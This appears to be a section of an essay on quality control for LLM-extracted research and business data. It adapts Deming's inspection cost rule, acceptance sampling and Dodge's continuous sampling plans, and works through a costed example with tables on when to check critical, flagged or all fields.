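SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so the break-even fault rate was 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, and testing all 60 circuits in each television wasted $17.76 per set. A department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, which made its break-even rate 0.05%. Because 0.1% of its transactions contained mistakes,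 checking them all was cheaper than checking none.

The same reasoning works for extracted data. If someone checks a share c of N fields, the checks and the remaining errors together cost

N × p × L + c × N × (k − p × s × L)

The total changes in a straight line as c, the share of fields checked, rises, so checking either no fields (c = 0) or all of them (c = 1) gives the lowest total.

Deming's rule covers one kind of part and assumes that the factory tests the finished product, that a bad part always makes the product fail, and that replacements are available. Extracted data rarely meet these conditions. A table with a wrong sample size does not fail a final test, so the error can reach a published result unnoticed.

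The process must also be stable. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, describes a stable process as one whose variation is random, which lets a manufacturer predict the quality of tomorrow's output. Factories achieve stability only by removing particular causes of trouble one by one. An LLM with a fixed prompt may be stable on one journal's papers and then fail on a batch of old scans. Even when the rule favours no inspection, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough parts to know that the process is still stable.

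Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection systems, analysed several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money when the rule called for it. In several of these cases, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely because the process did not improve enough.

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the rule's logic but objects that the cost of letting a defect through is hard to measure, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. This is a serious problem for research data too, but the researcher does not need an exact figure. In the example with 5% errors, they only have to judge whether a missed error costs more or less than $50.

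When an answer's confidence score is near the break-even point, a tiny change in the score can reverse the decision about whether to check it. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) tested a rule that accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 90%. Recalibrating one model's scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. If the scores are accurate, the two policies cost almost the same, because a check near the break-even point costs about as much as it saves, but the reviewers' workload nearly quadruples.

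The biggest weakness of a single all-or-none decision is that it ignores differences between fields in how likely they are to be wrong and how serious an error would be. The researcher can solve this by dividing the fields into groups and applying the rule to each group. Li and colleagues propose three groups for data from medical trials, according to whether an LLM can work alone, a person should review its output or the task needs human judgement.

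### Which lessons from trials carry over

Naming the critical data in advance and checking a few records for repeated mistakes both work as well for an LLM's table as for a trial.

Preventing errors usually takes less work than finding them later. I-SPY COVID's daily checklists helped keep its data clean, and a researcher can do something similar by testing the prompt and field definitions on a few papers before running the whole job. In *BatteryLake*, a person confirms which column of a raw file holds which measurement before any software converts the file. Zhu and colleagues point out that a wrong match is far easier to fix then.

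The finding that full checking is rarely worth its cost may not apply to AI-extracted data, because it comes from trial databases, which usually start with errors in well under 1% of fields. If checking a field costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, each corrected error costs $500 when 0.5% of fields are wrong, $50 when 5% are wrong and $17 when 15% are wrong.

Trials also average over many patients. If staff record one patient's weight as 86 kilograms when it was 68, the average for 500 patients moves by 36 grams. But if a doctor uses an LLM to find that patient's weight and calculates a dose from it, the dose reflects the whole error. The same applies to a contract's termination date or a company's total debt. Averaging also doesn't help if an LLM makes the same mistake in every document.

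### A worked plan

All the inputs to this example plan are assumed. An LLM has extracted 10,000 fields from 200 papers, and 5% of the fields are wrong. Five fields in each paper, 1,000 in total, are critical because the main result depends on them. A check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

Warning signs, such as disagreement between two LLMs, flag 1,800 (20%) of the 9,000 other fields, and these contain 70% of the errors in that group. Flagging 20% is realistic, since about 24% of the field checks in the test by Marques and colleagues still needed a person. The 70% is less certain because the quality of warning signs varies widely between jobs.

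| Fields checked | Cost of checks | Errors left | Errors left in critical fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 500 | 50 |
| A random 10% | $2,000 | 460 | 46 |
| All critical fields and the flagged 20% of the rest | $5,600 | 208 | 10 |
| All | $20,000 | 100 | 10 |

In the targeted plan, the checker corrects 40 of the 50 errors in the critical fields and misses 10. The flagged fields contain 315 of the other 450 errors, of which the checker corrects 252 and misses 63. All 135 errors in the 7,200 unflagged fields remain, so the total left is 10 + 63 + 135 = 208 errors.

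Correcting one error costs about $14 in the flagged fields, $50 in the critical fields and $133 in the unflagged ones. If an uncaught error costs $1,000 in a critical field and $75 elsewhere, the cost rule favours checking only the critical and flagged fields, and all of them. Counting both the checks and the remaining errors, this plan costs $30,450, compared with $36,750 for a full check, $79,050 for the random 10% and $83,750 for no checking.

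Having a second person check the 1,000 critical fields again would improve the plan, for another $2,000. If this person catches 80% of the ten remaining errors, two are left, and each correction has cost $250. Errors that survive one check are probably harder to spot than average, so the second person may catch fewer than eight. The second check still pays for itself if it finds more than two errors.

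The other addition is a random sample of 300 unflagged fields, which costs $600. It will probably turn up four or five errors, and correcting them saves only about $340. The remaining $260 or so pays for an estimate of how many errors the warning signs have missed. The whole plan now costs $8,200 and leaves about 196 errors. With the cost of those errors included, the total is about $24,700, compared with $30,750 for a full check with the same second look at the critical fields.

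None of these figures include missing rows, which the researcher can look for by reading 20 randomly chosen papers from start to finish. This would cost $400 at half an hour per paper. If 14% of the 200 papers have missing rows, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### When a different plan is better

The table compares the targeted plan, before the two additions, with the alternatives as one assumption changes at a time. The last column shows the extra $14,400 cost of a full check divided by the number of extra errors it removes.

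| Assumption changed | No checking | Random 10% | Targeted plan | Full check | Cost per extra error removed by a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 460 | 208 | 100 | $133 |
| 0.5% of fields are wrong | 50 | 46 | 21 | 10 | $1,333 |
| 15% of fields are wrong | 1,500 | 1,380 | 624 | 300 | $44 |
| Checkers catch 50% of errors | 500 | 475 | 318 | 250 | $213 |
| Flagged fields hold 40% of the rest's errors | 500 | 460 | 316 | 100 | $67 |
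| Flags are no better than chance | 500 | 460 | 388 | 100 | $50 |
| Checkers spoil 1% of correct values | 500 | 470 | 232 | 195 | $386 |

A full check always leaves the fewest errors, but it is worth the extra cost only if an ordinary error costs more than the figure in the last column. At $75 per error, a full check is worth it when 15% of the fields are wrong or when the flagged fields hold 40% or fewer of the errors. It is poor value if checkers wrongly change 1% of the correct values, because it then creates 95 new errors while removing 400.

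When only 0.5% of fields are wrong, even the targeted plan involves too much checking, because each correction in the flagged fields costs $143. The researcher should instead check only the critical fields, and check them once. Risk-based monitoring works in a similar way in clinical trials, where errors are about that rare.

Flags are also less useful when errors are rare, because a larger share of them are false alarms. About one in six flagged fields is wrong when the table starts with 5% errors, but only one in 57 when it starts with 0.5%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, similarly concludes that using LLMs as verifiers is useful mainly where errors are common or a person filters out the false alarms.

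The cost of an ordinary error matters as much as the error rate. Under the original assumptions, the researcher should check only the critical fields if an ordinary error costs less than $14, use the targeted plan if it costs between $14 and $133, and check everything if it costs more. These limits rise in proportion to the price of a check. At the $18 per field that I-SPY COVID paid, they would be about $129 and $1,200.

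### When to widen the check

The random sample of 300 unflagged fields helps the researcher tell which of these situations applies. If the checker finds e errors in the sample, checking the other unflagged fields will cost about $600 / e for each error corrected, which is $150 for four errors and $50 for twelve. If an ordinary error costs $75, the researcher should check the rest when the sample contains eight or more errors.

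The count can mislead by chance. If the flags work as well as assumed, the checker will still find eight or more errors about one time in 12. If the flags are useless, the checker will find fewer than eight about as often. A larger sample would reduce both risks.

Before checking everything, the researcher should see whether the errors have something in common:

- If two or more are in the same column, check that column in all 200 papers, which costs $400. If one column contained 100 of the 135 unflagged errors, the sample would reveal at least two of them about 85% of the time.
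- If several are in the same paper, check the whole paper and any others with a similar layout.
- If the errors have one cause, correct it throughout the table and draw a fresh sample.
- If they have no common cause, compare the cost of checking with the cost of a better prompt or model. Halving the starting error rate would also halve the number of errors left by the targeted plan, from 208 to 104.

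The critical fields need a stricter limit of their own. Lonkar argues that organisations should set such limits before seeing any results, and that a good average should not make up for failures in critical fields. The researcher might allow at most five errors in the 1,000 critical fields.

The second check helps show whether the table meets that limit. ASTM (2021), an American standards organisation, calls a similar practice "checking inspection", in which a manufacturer samples items its inspectors have already checked to measure how well they did. If both people are equally good at finding errors and every error is equally hard to find, dividing the number the second person finds by the number the first found gives an estimate of the share each person misses. If the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 8, each misses about 20%, and about two errors remain. If the second finds 20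 instead, each misses about half, and about 20 errors remain. That is well over the limit, so the critical fields need a third check or a different method, such as having someone extract them again without seeing the table.

Some jobs never finish because new documents keep arriving, as when a company extracts data from every invoice it receives. Harold Dodge, who popularised acceptance sampling, designed a plan for factory production lines that suits such jobs. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every item until a chosen number in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction. If the inspector finds a defect, they go back to checking every item.

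Suppose the company requires 50 correct fields in a row before it switches to checking one field in ten. If 5% of fields are wrong and the checker notices every error, it will take an average of 240 fields to find 50 correct ones in a row, and the checker will check about 59% of all fields in the long run. If 0.5% are wrong, it will take an average of 57 fields, and the long-run share will be about 12%. The amount of checking adjusts to the error rate, so nobody has to estimate that rate.

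One error may be too few to trigger a return to full checking. An ASTM standard includes a milder version in which full checking resumes only after a set number of defects. It also warns that long periods of full checking call for action, which for an LLM would mean improving the extraction.

In a 1942 statement quoted by NIST, Dodge said that inspection should increase with the importance of what is being checked and decrease as the results improve. A company can follow this by checking one ordinary field in ten, then one in twenty after several clean months, while still checking every payment amount.

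A company should return to full checking when it starts using a new model, prompt or type of document. Western Electric, the former American telephone manufacturer, wrote in its quality handbook that factories commonly inspected every unit when a job was just going into production, when a defect could injure someone, or when the process produced so many defects that workers had to sort the output continually.
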